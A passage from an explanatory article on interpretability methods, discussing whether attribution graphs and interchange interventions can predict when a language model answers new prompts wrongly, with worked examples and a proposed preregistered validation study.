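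They also used a flagged graph to correct an error. On 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Setting one late feature associated with multiplication to zero made it add 7 first and reach 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a weak feature. These interventions are evidence that particular features play a causal role, but two chosen cases can't show how often the method would work.

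### Checking for the right intermediate value

Instead of comparing whole graphs, one can check whether the model has computed the particular value that the task requires. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, turned the interchange intervention into a prediction of this kind. In IOI, the required value is whether the right name comes first or second. Using tested prompts, they located the part of the activations that holds this value. For each new prompt they then:

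1. ran the model and recorded that part of its activations;
2. inserted the recording into runs on several tested prompts with other names;
3. checked how reliably those runs gave the name in the expected position;
4. used the result as a score for whether the model's answer to the new prompt was right.

Tests of the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered five tasks and ten changes to the prompts, such as typos, translation and new wordings. The method gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. For IOI with names from another language, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence. For questions about prices with an unfamiliar currency sign, the figures were 0.856 and 0.631. On ordinary exam questions from MMLU, where researchers know little about the mechanism, confidence did slightly better, with 0.810 against 0.785.

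Step 3 needs an expected position. Huang and colleagues say this can come from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it. Working it out from the prompt amounts to knowing the right answer, which would make a near-perfect score less impressive. They also picked changes that noticeably lowered accuracy and tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the scores don't show how well the method would find rare errors among ordinary prompts.

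Some parts in early layers passed the interchange test almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right. A part can therefore have a causal role and recur on every prompt without helping to predict whether the answer is right.

### Wrong answers from matching graphs

These results fit with several ways in which a new prompt can match the tested ones and still get a wrong answer.

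The model may use an additional mechanism on the new prompt. Suppose that on both the tested and the new prompt, the features in the pruned graph add 2.2 to the preference for the right answer and subtract 1.8. These features make up 80 per cent of the total absolute contribution of 5.0, and pruning removes the rest. If the removed features add 1.0 on the tested prompt and subtract 1.0 on the new one, the total preferences are 1.4 and −0.6. The model then gets only the tested prompt right, even though the two pruned graphs are identical, weights included. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts that repeat both names, where connections outside the published circuit weaken the right answer. A tester should therefore compare the shared part of the graphs and also measure how much influence lies outside it.

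Matching edges can also carry different values. Suppose a model answers questions about state capitals by going from the city to its state and then to the capital, but has learned the wrong state for one small town. If the analyst labels features by role, the graph for that town matches the others. If the labels name specific features, the graph differs from the others, but no more than the graphs for two correctly answered cities in different states differ from each other. Neither similarity score reveals the error, because the model follows the usual steps but retrieves the wrong state.

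A model can use the same mechanism on every prompt and still get some of them wrong. For example, a model that adds two-digit numbers column by column but never carries would follow the same steps for 23 + 45 and 27 + 45, correctly giving 68 for the first but wrongly giving 62 for the second. If none of the tested sums needed a carry, the model would get them all right, even though random last digits need one 45 per cent of the time.

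A model can also change circuits without losing much accuracy, as phi-1.5 did on the Boolean expressions with "and", so a mismatch doesn't prove failure. How much a match helps in practice depends on how much more common matches are among right answers than among wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of new prompts, and its graph matches on 80 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Among the prompts that match, accuracy is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or 92 per cent. A match therefore raises the tester's confidence by only two percentage points, and a measure that takes less work might have done as well.

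### A decisive test

Huang and colleagues' method comes close to testing the inference, but it requires a known mechanism and does not score how similar graphs are. A decisive study would fix a similarity score in advance and test whether it predicts errors better than simpler measures do.

1. Choose several tasks on which the model sometimes fails, and write many wordings of each. Include prompts that look like tested ones but often fail, such as IOI prompts that repeat both names, and prompts that look different but usually succeed, such as translations.
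2. Divide the wordings into a development set and a held-out set, and hold out some tasks entirely. New names in an old template are too easy a test.
3. On the development set, choose the extraction method, the pruning rule, the way of matching nodes and the similarity score. Publish these choices before running any held-out prompt.
4. For each held-out prompt, build a graph that explains the answer the model actually favours. A graph that explains the right answer would give the solution away.
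5. Score the graph's average similarity to the graphs of the most similar tested prompts that the model answered correctly.
6. Record simpler measures for the same prompt. These should include the probability of the model's answer, the similarity of the text to the nearest tested prompt, and the similarity of the raw activations.
7. Predict whether each answer is right with and without the graph score, and compare the two sets of predictions.

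For step 7, a simple model would be

log-odds(right) = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × text similarity + b₃ × activation similarity + b₄ × graph similarity,

with the coefficients fitted on the development set and then left alone. The result that matters is how much the last term improves the predictions on held-out wordings. Text similarity is an essential baseline because prompts with similar words tend to have similar graphs. Without it, a graph score could succeed just by detecting that a new prompt resembles an old one.

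The study needs enough wrong answers to estimate AUROC precisely. With 100 wrong and 100 right, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.07. With 20 wrong and 180 right, the margin is about 0.13, which could hide most of the differences the study would look for. The real margins will be wider because prompts that share a wording tend to succeed or fail together, so the analysis should resample whole wordings instead of single prompts.

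A further experiment could test whether any gain comes from the mechanism. When the graph score correctly predicts an error, the researchers would replace the activations that differ from those on tested prompts and check whether the answer improves. As a control, they would make equally large replacements elsewhere. If the graph score helps on new wordings but not on held-out tasks, as Zhao and colleagues' transfer results suggest it might, testers would have to calibrate it for each task. If it adds no predictive power beyond confidence and text similarity, a matching graph would not be a reason to test the new prompt less.
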